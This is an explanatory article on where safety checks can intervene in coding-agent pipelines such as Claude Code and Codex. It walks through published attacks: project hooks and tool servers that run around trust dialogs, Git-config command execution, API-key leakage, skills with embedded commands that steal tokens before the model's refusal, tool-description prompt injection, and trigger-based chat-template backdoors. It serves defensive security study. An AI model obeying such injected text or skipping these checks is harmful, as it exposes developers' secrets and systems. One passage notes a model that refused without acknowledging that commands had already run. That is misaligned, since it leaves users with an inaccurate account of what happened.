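# Where in an agent pipeline a safety check can intervene

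## What is an agent pipeline, and when does a check intervene in it?

An AI agent is a language model that works inside ordinary software and acts through it. By itself, the model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the operations specified in its output, and feeds the results back for another round. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming. A developer types a request in plain English, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the developer's machine until the job is finished. The agent's pipeline is the whole sequence of stages, from starting the program to the last result.

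Some of those stages have effects, meaning that they change something outside the model or disclose data, for example by writing a file, running a command or sending a message. Safety checks exist to prevent harmful effects, and they run at different points in the sequence. A check can stop an action only if the action has not yet happened, it passes through the point where the check runs, and the check can recognise it there. How much protection a check gives therefore depends a good deal on the order of events.

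### One session from start to finish

Suppose a developer copies a software project from the internet, opens a terminal in the project's folder, starts a coding agent and asks it to make the failing tests pass. The harness does a fair amount of work before the model reads that request.

An agent pipeline begins with its settings. Claude Code looks for settings in several files, and Anthropic explains that the file a setting is in determines whom it applies to. Some of these files belong to the developer, some belong to an employer, and others come with the project, written by whoever wrote the project. Settings can also register lifecycle hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at a set event, such as the start of a session or the moment before an operation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* that the model doesn't choose these commands, so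 its refusal cannot prevent them from running.

The tools, which are the operations the model may ask for, come next. The harness supplies some of them. Others come from tool servers, which are outside programs that the harness starts or contacts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such connections. The harness also looks for skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a particular task. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the model gets a short description of each skill at the start of the session and the full text only when it uses the skill. A scan of the model's input at the start would therefore miss most of what a skill contains.

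The harness then assembles the context, which is everything the model gets to read at one step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex does this. The base instructions and tool definitions go in first. Next is a message explaining which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask permission, followed by any instructions from the developer's configuration file, further instructions gathered from several sources, and a note naming the current folder. The developer's request comes last. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, and the gathered instructions have the same role as the developer's request.

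The harness then calls the model and parses the reply, which is either a closing message to the user or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to perform a named operation with given arguments. It is only text, so it doesn't change anything on disk until the harness executes it. The harness decides whether to authorise the call, executes it if authorised, and appends the output to the context. Then it calls the model again.

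Anthropic describes a session much like this one. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. This takes five tool calls, all from a one-sentence instruction. Before the first call, the harness reads the settings, runs any session-start hooks and sets up the tool servers. It then goes through authorisation for each call, and any hook set to run before a tool call runs each time.

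Outside parties can also influence the model through the returned output. A file, a web page or a bug report can contain sentences phrased as orders, and the model reads them in the same context as the developer's request. Prompt injection is text from an outside party that a model takes as instructions. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), quoting earlier research in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, write that it works because these applications "blur the line between data and instructions". Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, cite a case in which the titles of bug reports alone led an agent to run shell commands. The agent was sorting the reports in a copy of the workflow used by Cline, an open-source coding agent.

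### Five kinds of check

Five kinds of check turn up again and again in these systems. Each has its own place in the session.

| Check | Stage at which it acts | What it works from | What it can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model call | The context | A tool call, by never writing it |
| Input or output classifier | Before or after the model call | Incoming text, or the model's reply | The input, the reply or the proposed call |
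| Permission rule | Authorisation | The tool's name and arguments | The call |
| Human approval | Authorisation | Whatever the prompt displays | The call |
| Operating-system sandbox | Execution | The file or network address a running process asks for | That one access |

Trained refusal is a model's learned tendency to decline harmful requests. It is a model-level defence because it relies on the model's own reading and judgement, and it covers only operations that the model itself would have to request. A classifier is a separate model that judges a piece of text. Older chat systems put classifiers on the model's input and output, and agents have added a later check. In Claude Code's "auto" mode, a classifier reviews most actions just before they run and blocks those it judges risky, without asking the developer. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in this mode by default.

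Permission rules are plain code. The harness compares the tool call with lists of what to deny, ask about and allow. Anthropic states that the harness, not the model, enforces these rules, so an instruction in the prompt changes what the model tries but not what the harness permits. If a call needs human approval, the session pauses, and the developer sees the command and answers yes or no. The sandbox comes last, when the command is already running. The operating system limits which files and network addresses the command, and any processes it starts, can reach.

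The order of checks matters even within the authorisation stage. Anthropic's software kit for building agents processes a tool call in six steps: hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules, and a callback, which is a function the developer can use to ask the user a question or run more code. If an earlier step approves a call, the callback never runs. So if a developer puts a safety check in the callback and also adds the tool to the allow list, the check won't run for most of that tool's calls. A check in a hook still runs for those calls because hooks come first.

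When a check denies a call, the model receives the rejection as the call's result and typically tries another way to reach the same goal. The check then has to judge that attempt too.

To find out how common such protections are, Zhu and colleagues checked 40 coding harnesses for ten security mechanisms, or 400 combinations in all. They confirmed the mechanism in 205, found it absent in 83, and could not determine whether it was present in the remaining 112. About half of the confirmed mechanisms are off by default. The researchers then ran coding tasks with planted attacks on six harnesses, all using the same underlying model. Turning on automatic approval, which removes the human from the authorisation stage, raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 29.2% to 95.6%. The agents also completed more of their legitimate tasks. The confirmation step had therefore been hindering legitimate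 work as well as attacks, which partly explains why people switch it off.

### When a check intervenes

A check intervenes in an action when it gives its verdict before the action takes effect, has the facts on which the effect depends, and can block the effect if the verdict is no. An enforcement point is a place in the system where a check can meet all three conditions.

For example, midway through the session the model sends the harness a request to run `rm -r build`, which deletes the folder named "build" and everything in it. This is usually harmless because the computer can regenerate the files in such folders, but in this project somebody has stored the only copy of a customer's data there.

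The first condition is timing. A classifier that reads the session log once a minute might correctly flag the deletion forty seconds after the folder is gone. Trained refusal can also come too late. If a hook that runs at the start of the session deletes the folder, the folder is gone before the model has read anything. Timing matters less for effects that can be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before the model edits it, so a developer can reverse a bad edit. But Anthropic notes that these copies do not cover remote databases or deployments, and restoring a file cannot take back a password that the agent has already sent to a stranger.

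A check can also run in time and still lack the relevant facts. Suppose the developer has written a rule that denies every command beginning with `rm`. The rule looks only at the command's text, so it stops this command but doesn't match a short Python script that removes the same folder. Whether the script runs then depends on the other rules and the permission mode. Anthropic warns that a rule of this kind covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Even when the rule matches, the text doesn't show which folder would be deleted, since many projects have a folder called "build" and the result depends on where the command runs. It also doesn't show what is inside the folder, which determines whether the loss matters. If a check does look all this up, the folder can still change between the verdict and the deletion, a problem known as time of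 check to time of use (TOCTOU).

Finally, a monitoring program might receive the command, the location and the contents of the folder, and correctly identify the command as harmful in time to stop it, but only be able to post a warning in a chat channel. The harness runs the command without waiting for the monitor, and the folder is deleted. An instruction in the project's files asking the agent never to delete anything has a similar limit. It may well influence the model, but the harness won't block a command because of it.

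The conditions apply to a check and an action together, so one check can meet them for some actions and fail them for others. In Codex, for example, the sandbox confines the harness's own shell tool, but Bolin writes that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. The shell command that deletes "build" runs inside the sandbox. If the model uses a connected file server to delete the same folder, the sandbox does not confine the process that deletes it.

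A less obvious problem with the second condition is that "the facts on which the effect depends" are in different places. The operating system has the exact file a process is about to remove, but no record of whether the developer wanted it removed. The model can read the conversation, which may establish what the developer wanted but doesn't show which file a path will lead to when the operating system follows it. A sandbox that lets the agent write anywhere in the project will correctly apply that rule and let it delete the project. So moving a check closer to the effect tends to give it more precise information about the action but less about the action's purpose.

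### The reference monitor

Computer security faced a version of this problem in 1972, when a panel advised the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Until then, defence had mostly meant keeping outsiders away from the machine. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), instead assumed an attacker with a legitimate account who could write and run programs on the machine. A barrier around the machine can't stop such an attacker, so the defence has to be in whatever controls the running programs.

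Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Every time a program tries to use a piece of data, another program or a device, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what the user behind the program may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. A mechanism that implements the idea has to satisfy three requirements:

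- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter the check can alter its verdicts.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson reasons from the second requirement that if the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) applies this to the operating system itself. The third requirement follows from the panel's low opinion of testing by attack. A team of friendly attackers can reveal flaws, but if it finds none, the security of the system is still unknown, so confidence requires a mechanism that people can examine in full.

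Anderson applied the requirements to a real system, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. If GCOS III itself is counted as the check, then the check contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

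A coding harness is in a similar position. The model cannot access the disk directly, so it sends requests to the harness, which carries them out with the developer's full permissions. A permission rule governs the request but may not cover everything the request sets off. Anthropic gives the example of a script that opens files itself and so writes to a folder that a rule had closed to the agent's file tools. By Anderson's corollary, every script and hook that escapes the check is part of the security apparatus, whoever wrote it. The third requirement is also hard for trained refusal and classifiers to meet. Either may be very good at recognising harm, but nobody can yet examine a large neural network completely and establish that it gives the right verdict in every case.

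In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in computers. Hegelich and colleagues apply several of them to coding harnesses, and three bear directly on where checks belong. One is complete mediation, which requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder meant this to include startup, recovery from a failure and shutdown, when designers tend to forget it. They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing an earlier decision, as a coding harness now does when the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", because the authority may have changed since.

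Least privilege means that every program should run with only the powers its job requires. This limits the damage when a check fails, since a harness can't delete customer data it has no access to. Coding agents usually start with broad powers instead. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can in principle run any command the developer could. The developer then restricts it with rules and a sandbox.

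Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses anything not expressly permitted. One reason to do this is that people notice mistakes in a list of permitted commands more easily than in a list of forbidden ones. If the permitted list omits a command the developer needs, the agent gets stuck and somebody soon fixes the list. If the forbidden list has a gap, everything keeps working, so the gap may remain until an attacker finds it. Claude Code supports both arrangements. In "don't ask" mode, the harness denies any call that would otherwise prompt the user. In "bypass permissions" mode, it approves nearly everything that no rule or hook forbids.

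None of this would necessarily save the folder. The developer is allowed to delete "build" and the agent runs on the developer's behalf, so even a faultless reference monitor would let the command through. Its table lists permissions but doesn't record where the instruction to delete came from. If that instruction came from a sentence in a stranger's bug report, the agent has become what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program led to use its own authority for someone who has none.

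## What can run before the user has agreed to anything?

A stranger's bug report can influence an agent only once the model reads it, but settings that come with a project can take effect earlier, because the harness acts on them while it starts up. A team may keep these settings in the project's repository, the folder that holds the code and its recorded history, so that every machine uses the same tool servers or runs the same hook to tidy the code after each edit. Anyone who can change the repository can then change what the harness does on a colleague's computer.

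In most coding agents, the harness therefore shows a workspace trust dialog when a developer starts the agent in an unfamiliar folder. If the developer confirms that they trust the folder, the harness loads the project's configuration. If they decline, the agent typically falls back to a limited read-only mode or doesn't work as expected, according to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*.

Before it shows the trust dialog, the harness has to work out which folder it is in and whether the developer has already trusted that folder. It may also read settings and gather facts about the project. If any of these steps runs a command or sends data, the developer can't prevent it by answering no, because the dialog can block only what the harness does after the answer.

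### Three flaws in Claude Code

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three such flaws they found in Claude Code for the security firm Check Point. Anthropic fixed all three before publication, though not all in the same way.

One flaw involved lifecycle hooks. The researchers added a hook to a project's settings that would open the calculator at the start of a session, as a harmless stand-in for an attacker's program. When they started Claude Code, the trust dialog warned that it might execute files "with your permission". They chose "Yes, proceed", and the calculator opened at once. They had expected a second prompt because Claude Code asked before the model ran a shell command. The hook ran only after the user accepted the trust dialog, so declining would have stopped it, but nothing on the screen showed that the project had a hook.

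The researchers reported this on 21 July 2025, and on 26 August Anthropic finished its fix, which reworded the warning. Anthropic conceded in its advisory, reproduced in GitLab's database of software flaws, that the old warning "did not properly document" that saying yes allowed files to run without further confirmation. Hooks still ran after the user said yes, but the new wording made it clearer what the user was agreeing to.

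The new dialog included a warning that the project's tool servers might run commands, so the researchers looked for a way to start a server without the user's approval. They found two settings that approve tool servers in advance, so that team members don't each have to approve them by hand. The project's own settings file could contain them, which let whoever wrote that file consent on the user's behalf. With these set, Claude Code started the researchers' server immediately, and the calculator opened on top of the unanswered trust dialog.

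Anthropic received that report on 3 September 2025 and fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-59536) on 22 September. This time, the fix prevented tool servers from starting until the user had answered the dialog, even if the project's settings approved them.

The remaining flaw could be exploited without running a command, because a project's settings could change the internet address to which Claude Code sends its requests to the model. The researchers routed these requests through a program that records traffic, and saw several go out before they could answer the dialog. Every request contained the user's full API key, a secret string that identifies an account and lets its holder run up charges on it. An attacker who supplied the address would have received the key from anyone who started Claude Code in the folder, including people who were about to answer no. A stolen key also gave access to files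 that colleagues had uploaded to a shared workspace, so the harm could spread beyond one developer.

The researchers reported this on 28 October 2025 and date the fix to 28 December (CVE-2026-21852). They say Anthropic again delayed the effect, this time by blocking all network requests until the user has confirmed trust. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, a later investigation of trust dialogs, instead reports that Claude Code no longer accepts the address from project settings. The difference matters if the user trusts a malicious project, because a fix that only delayed the requests would still let the key go to the attacker's address once the user agreed.

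### Other ways round the dialog

Git, the program that keeps a project's history, offers another way to run code before the user has agreed to anything. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry logged what Claude Code did before the dialog and found that it used Git to check which files had changed. Each repository has its own Git settings file, and one setting names a command for Git to run when it looks for changes. This routine check could therefore run a command that a stranger had chosen.

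Anthropic first stopped making that request before the dialog. A later version still ran five other Git commands at that point, and Nizry found a different Git setting that could make one of them run a stranger's program. By 16 December 2025, Anthropic had postponed all operations that run commands until after the user answered, so it no longer had to know in advance which commands were dangerous.

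The same request to Git had already let attackers past the trust dialogs of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code and JetBrains' programming tools, in flaws catalogued in 2021 and 2022. Heaton (2026) reports in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* that in September 2026 the security company Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven command-line agents, all of which ran a command named in a repository's Git settings. On Claude Code and Hermes, the command ran before the user had accepted the trust dialog, and on Qwen Code it ran before the user had even logged in. Manifold explains in Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* that the attack is limited in practice because cloning a repository, the usual way to copy one, doesn't copy its Git settings. The project has to arrive as a complete folder, for example in a zip file or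 on a shared drive.

A repository can also interfere with the decision to show the dialog. OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) describes a case from March 2026. Claude Code read its permission mode, which determines how much it asks the user, from the project's settings before it decided whether to show the dialog. A malicious project could therefore set a permissive mode without the dialog appearing. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD, 2026) records another case, which affected versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83. A repository could be made to look like part of a folder the user had already trusted, and Claude Code would then skip the dialog and run the project's hooks. The attacker had to know or guess the location of a trusted folder. Both cases violate Anderson's requirement that a check be tamper-proof, because the harness relied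 on information from the files it was deciding whether to trust.

OpenAI's Codex had a comparable weakness in 2025. Mill and Vanunu (2025) explain in *CVE-2025-61260 — OpenAI Codex CLI* that a file in the repository could redirect Codex to a configuration folder inside the project. Codex then started the tool servers listed there without asking for approval. OpenAI's fix of 20 August 2025 stopped project files from redirecting the configuration, but didn't add a dialog or delay the servers.

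Similar reports continued through 2026. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, ran a repository's commands before verifying that the repository was trusted. Its maker fixed this in three days and then closed the report as merely informative, according to *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026). KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026) lists two more cases from October: JetBrains' agent Junie started tool servers from untrusted projects, and Z.ai's ZCode connected to servers named in a repository without asking the user.

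Companies often run agents in "headless" mode, without a terminal or a person to ask for agreement, on servers that automatically examine changes submitted by outsiders. In this mode, Google's Gemini CLI used to trust every folder when it loaded settings. In an advisory quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Google acknowledged that this could let a submitted change run code on the server. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 10.0, the highest possible score. Google now requires operators who use headless mode to configure trust explicitly.

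Claude Code doesn't show its dialog in headless mode either. Adversa AI tested this on its own repository, using Anthropic's official add-on for running Claude Code on GitHub's servers. The add-on automatically approves a project's tool servers. Seconds after the job began, the test server had sent out the machine's environment variables, where such jobs often keep passwords and keys.

### What a yes covers

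Even when the harness waits for an answer, a yes can start programs before the user types a prompt. Adversa AI found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub's Copilot CLI could all start a project's tool servers as soon as the user accepted the trust dialog. The servers run as ordinary programs with the user's full privileges and can read files outside the project. In all four tools, yes is preselected, so the user only has to press Enter.

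The dialogs differ in how much information they give the user. Gemini CLI lists the tool servers by name. Cursor warns about them but doesn't list them, and Copilot CLI asks only whether the user trusts the folder. Claude Code's dialog used to include a warning about tool servers and an option to continue without them, but Anthropic removed both in version 2.1. The new dialog asks "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and adds that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". This change undid the wording fix of August 2025, but Anthropic kept the later fix that makes tool servers wait until the user answers.

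Codex runs a project's hook only after the user has trusted the folder and reviewed the hook's exact definition. It stores a fingerprint of the definition, a short code computed from its contents, and skips the hook if the definition has changed since the review. But Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports that a tool server declared in the same project starts without this additional review. An attacker who can't get a hook approved can use a tool server instead.

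The Datadog researchers also found a way to run code in Claude Code without a hook or a tool server. When a program runs Git by name, the operating system searches a list of folders for it, and a project's settings could change that list. After the user trusted the project, Claude Code ran Git as usual at start-up, but the operating system launched a program of the same name that the researchers had placed in the repository. That program could pass each request on to the real Git, so the session continued normally.

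### When the trusted thing changes

A user's approval also stays in force after the approved files change. Mindgard, a security company, reported in February 2026 that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all tie trust to a folder's location, not its contents. Suppose a developer trusts a harmless project in January, and in July someone changes the command that starts one of its tool servers. When the developer downloads the latest version and starts the agent, the new command runs without a new approval prompt. This is a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw. All three vendors closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability.

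Plugins create the same problem on a larger scale. A plugin is a package of extensions for an agent, which can include skills, hooks and tool servers, and many people may install the same one. The user agrees to install the package without agreeing to each part. Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code's plugin updates are not verified, so a user who reinstalls a plugin gets the latest version, whether it came from the plugin's developers or from someone who broke into their account. Marketplaces can tie a plugin to a specific reviewed version. But *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that researchers at AIR Security showed in September 2026 that four major agents never checked whether the code they received matched that version.

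An update can add a hook to a plugin that had none when the user accepted it. Li and colleagues tested this attack, assuming that the user had installed the plugin and received the update. They ran 40 attack cases on each of 25 combinations of seven harnesses and five models, for 1,000 runs in all. The runs took place in temporary environments with made-up files and passwords. A run counted as a success only if checks outside the agent confirmed the whole intended effect, which happened in 770 runs (77.0%). Another 34 runs had part of the effect, and 196 failed.

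None of the runs ended in a block. The paper's introduction attributes this to the model, but its methods section defines a block as an interception by the harness. The model doesn't control what a hook runs, but it can affect whether the hook is triggered, since some hooks run only when there is a tool call and models differ in the tools they use. In Codex, the success rate was the same with every model tested. In OpenHarness, a different harness, it was 62.5% with one model and 85.0% with another.

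A smaller experiment in Claude Code compared two kinds of hook on the same 50 targets. Hooks that carried out the attack themselves succeeded 46 times. Hooks that only placed a malicious instruction in the model's context, and relied on the model to act on it, succeeded 28 times. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to this reliance on the model, but in 12 of the 22 failures of the second kind the hook never started, so the model's behavior can explain at most ten.

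Limits on what a running program could reach made some attacks less successful. Averaged across the harnesses, attacks that had to keep a connection open to the attacker succeeded 41.7% of the time, compared with 93.5% for attacks that tried to gain extra privileges. Scanning the plugins beforehand was less effective. The researchers tested three scanners on 40 malicious plugins and 40 harmless ones. Microsoft Defender detected none of the malicious plugins, a general code scanner found 19, and a set of rules the researchers wrote specifically for hooks found 20. Together the three missed 19 of the 40 (47.5%), though they raised no false alarms.

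Li and colleagues recommend that harnesses ask users to authorise each changed hook. They give the attack's success rate as zero when a new hook can't inherit the plugin's existing authorisation. The rate is zero because the attack can't load without that inheritance, so the figure doesn't show how many users would approve the new hook if asked.

### Is the user responsible after saying yes?

Anthropic told Adversa AI that accepting the dialog means consenting to the project's entire configuration. On this view, code execution is a flaw only if it happens before the user answers the dialog. OpenAI and Google gave Mindgard similar replies about changes made to a folder after the user had trusted it.

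There is some reason to let a user's agreement to work in a project also cover its hooks and tool servers, since a developer who trusts a project will probably run its code soon anyway, if only to test it. But when the agent runs the tests, the harness can apply its permission rules and sandbox to the command, while hooks and tool servers can start outside those protections. A user who agrees to let an agent work "here" may not expect the agreement to cover code that runs without them.

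Users may also struggle to judge a project before answering the dialog. Heaton describes developers who receive a project and want an agent to tell them what it does, but must answer the dialog before the agent can help. A careful developer could read the settings first, but would also need to follow every script the settings mention and understand what each setting can do. Datadog Security Labs offers a search for suspicious settings but cautions that an empty result doesn't show that a project is safe. An attacker can succeed if the developer misses a single hiding place. Attackers already exploit this difficulty. The Datadog researchers cite a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, after which Visual Studio Code ran a task from the project. Even a careful review can't reveal changes that will be made to a project later.

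Asking about each item separately would inform people better, but OpenAI told Mindgard that repeated prompts could cause approval fatigue, where people agree without reading. That worry is reasonable, because people readily switch off confirmations that slow down their work. Mindgard replies that these project settings rarely change, so most users would see no extra prompts on an ordinary day. Visual Studio Code already asks again when a tool server's configuration changes, and Cursor tied its approvals to the server's command in 2025 after a similar report. Mindgard's claim is an estimate, though, and it concerns project settings. Plugins that update often could produce many more prompts.

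The burden on the user also depends on how much each approval covers. Codex's fingerprint covers a hook's definition but not the scripts that the hook runs, so an attacker can change a script without needing new approval. Mindgard would include those scripts in the fingerprint. That would catch the attacker's change, but every legitimate edit to a script would also bring up the prompt again.

An agent can ignore a project's risky settings instead of asking the user about them. Claude Code already does this with some settings, including the one that turns on auto mode. Adversa AI proposes doing the same with the settings that approve tool servers, so that each developer would have to turn them on once in their own configuration. Teams would lose a little convenience, but settings in a stranger's repository could no longer approve its servers. This seems better than another warning, at least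 for settings that few projects need. It wouldn't help a developer who approves a malicious server by mistake, which is why Datadog Security Labs also advises opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment with no valuable passwords or keys.

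## What happens before the model reads its input?

After a developer trusts a project and types a request, the harness assembles the context. It loads skills and tool descriptions, attaches files and images, and uses a template to turn the conversation into a single sequence. These steps are all preprocessing, which is anything that happens to an input before the model reads it. Some of them run programs, and others add, remove or change text. Trained refusal can't prevent or undo any of this, because the model starts reading only after preprocessing ends.

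### Commands inside skills

A skill consists mostly of written instructions, but in Claude Code it can also contain shell commands. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* gives the example of a skill that summarises a developer's uncommitted changes. When someone uses it, Claude Code runs a Git command to list the changes and replaces the command in the skill with the output. The model then reads the list and the request to summarise it, but not the command.

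The feature saves time and money because the model doesn't need another round through the harness to request the command. Without the feature, the model may also skip the command and guess. A user of the Cursor editor made these points in *Dynamic context injection in Agent Skills*, a forum post asking Cursor to add the same feature.

Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) tests whether a model can still refuse a malicious skill that uses embedded commands. The researchers started with Clawsights, a real skill offered as a leaderboard for Claude Code users. Its instructions had the agent fetch the user's GitHub token, a secret string that can give access to private code, and upload it with a usage report. The researchers redirected the upload to their own domain, copied the rest word for word, and ran the skill with Claude Opus 4.6 at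 its maximum reasoning setting. The model recognised the theft, described it and refused.

The researchers then moved the theft into embedded commands, which Claude Code ran while preparing the skill's text, fetching and uploading the token. The model read the remaining text and said it would not execute the skill, but the token had already been uploaded. This is arguably worse than saying nothing, since a victim who sees a refusal has no reason to cancel the token. The model did not acknowledge that the commands had run until the researchers pointed it out.

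Anthropic explains that embedded commands run "before Claude sees anything", so a more perceptive model would have been just as late. This order of events doesn't depend on which skills were tested, though a test of one skill can't establish how often such attacks would succeed. Perceptiveness matters when the model can read the whole skill, but it varies. In later tests, Opus 4.7 consistently ran what seems to have been the readable version of the skill without noticing the theft, though the researchers caution against treating this as a fixed property of the model.

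The version with embedded commands also contained a line that pre-approved every shell command while the skill was active, so the test doesn't show whether Claude Code's permission rules would have stopped the commands without that line. Anthropic's examples are consistent with such a check but don't prove that it exists. A skill that embeds commands for GitHub's command-line tool also pre-approves that tool, while the Git example embeds a read-only command and pre-approves nothing. Either way, the skill's author writes the pre-approval, and if the skill comes with a project, the pre-approval takes effect once the user accepts the trust dialog.

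Claude Code runs embedded commands by default. In early April 2026, Anthropic added a setting, `disableSkillShellExecution`, that replaces each command with a notice that policy has disabled it. An employer can apply the setting so that developers can't override it. Skills that come with Claude Code, and those that the employer distributes through its managed settings, can still run their commands. In all other skills, the setting blocks every embedded command, including the harmless Git summary as well as the theft.

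The model has some influence over whether a skill's commands run, because it can choose on its own to use a skill based on the short description. In *Supply-chain risk of agentic AI*, Olejnik exploits this with a description that presents the skill as essential preparation for every request. Another of Olejnik's demonstrations copies a skill to every computer named in the user's settings for remote logins, so that Claude Code on those machines might load it too. The skill spreads further only when someone runs Claude Code there, which wouldn't take long on a team that uses it daily.

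Claude Code can load skills from folders deep inside a project, so a developer who inspects only the top-level folder would miss them. It normally loads these skills when the agent first reads or edits a nearby file. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic restricted this for sessions with the shell sandbox on, so that skills in a subfolder load only if the developer starts Claude Code in that subfolder or moves the session there.

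A Claude Code skill may paste in strangers' comments on a proposed code change, and a comment could contain text that looks like an embedded command. Claude Code makes its substitutions only once, so it treats the comment as plain text and doesn't run the command. The model still reads the comment, so a stranger can attempt prompt injection this way.

### Tool descriptions

Tool servers can influence a model before it uses any of their tools. When a harness connects to a server through MCP, it requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns a description of each tool, and the harness adds the descriptions to the model's context. If a description contains an instruction, the model may follow it.

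*Jumping the line* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates this with a malicious tool's description, which falsely claimed that every shell command on the user's operating system had to begin with a certain extra command. That command opened the user's home folder to everyone on the computer. Trail of Bits reports that Claude Desktop and the other applications it tested followed the instruction when they used other tools. The model didn't have to call the malicious tool, so a check on calls to that tool would have had nothing to inspect.

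Trail of Bits concludes that malicious servers can "completely bypass" the requirement for users to approve tool calls. That is true of calls to the malicious tool, but the altered shell command is itself a tool call, which a permission rule or a person could still stop. However, many developers let commands run automatically. Those who review them often need the agent's help because they don't know the subject well, so they may not recognise a harmful addition to an unfamiliar command.

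Some of the other outcomes Trail of Bits describes don't require a suspicious tool call. A tool description might lead the model to suggest code with a subtle security flaw, or to leave a warning out of a summary. The harm here is in what the model writes, so a permission rule has no forbidden operation to match.

An attack can also stay inactive for most of a session. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes an attack that puts trigger phrases in a tool description and steals the user's whole conversation when one of them comes up. This is harder to detect than an attack that puts a strange command in front of every request.

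Reading the descriptions before connecting would help, but many programs make that difficult. Invariant Labs, another security company, points out that the model receives the whole description while the user usually sees a simplified version. Its example is a tool that adds two numbers. In a part the user is unlikely to see, the description instructs the model to read a configuration file and pass its contents to the tool as an extra argument.

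There is little later evidence on how programs handle these descriptions. Practical DevSecOps' *What is Tool Description Injection?*, a glossary entry, cites research in which seven major MCP applications all failed to validate descriptions adequately. The entry also claims that the attack works against "essentially every production MCP installation", but the finding doesn't support this. Poor validation lets a malicious description reach the model, but the finding doesn't show how often models obey one.

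A check on tool descriptions has to run when the harness lists the tools. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) introduces a program that sits between the harness and a tool server and can scan descriptions for injected instructions. The company also recommends recording each description and alerting the user if it changes. Such a scanner has to recognise malicious wording, so it will probably miss some.

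Removing a tool entirely is more reliable. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code rule that denies a whole tool also removes it from the context, so the model never reads its description. If the rule denies only certain uses, the description stays. A developer who distrusts a server should therefore block all its tools, even if only one can do anything dangerous.

### Chat templates

A language model reads a conversation, including any skills and tool descriptions, as one long sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. It has learned in training that certain tokens mark who is speaking. A small program called a chat template inserts these markers. When people download a model to run on their own machines, the template often comes in the same file as the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The software that runs the model executes the template at every call.

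A malicious template can attack the computer directly. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 flaw (CVE-2024-34359) in llama-cpp-python, a program for running downloaded models. The program didn't limit what templates could do, so a template could run any code its author chose. The maintainers fixed this by restricting the features available to templates.

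Even a restricted template can add text to the model's input, since that is its purpose. Fogel and colleagues used this to hide instructions. If *m* is the conversation, *T* the original template, *π* a hidden instruction and *τ* a trigger phrase, their altered template *T′* works like this:

- *T′(m)* = *π* followed by *T(m)*, if the latest user message contains *τ*
- *T′(m)* = *T(m)*, otherwise

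The hidden instruction goes before the operator's instructions, where models give it particular weight. The change takes fewer than ten lines. Without the trigger phrase, the modified template produces the same output as the original, so ordinary testing won't reveal the change.

The researchers tested this on eighteen models from seven families, with 500 factual questions for each condition. The trigger was a request to answer precisely, and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. The trigger alone, or the altered template alone, changed accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The wrong answers were easy to believe; for example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

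The attack also worked on agents. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks for testing prompt injection, it succeeded in 60.9% of cases with Mistral-8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. In most of the failed attacks on Qwen3-8B, the model either focused on the user's task or ran out of space while still reasoning, so its lower rate doesn't reflect better judgement.

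Fogel and colleagues write that the attack bypassed every defence they tested. Three of these defences, tested on a second benchmark, change the prompt. With two of them, Mistral-8B still carried out the attack in 78.7% and 82.0% of cases, compared with 83.0% without a defence. The third, a written instruction meant to prevent injection, lowered the rate to 36.2%, but the model then failed all its legitimate tasks.

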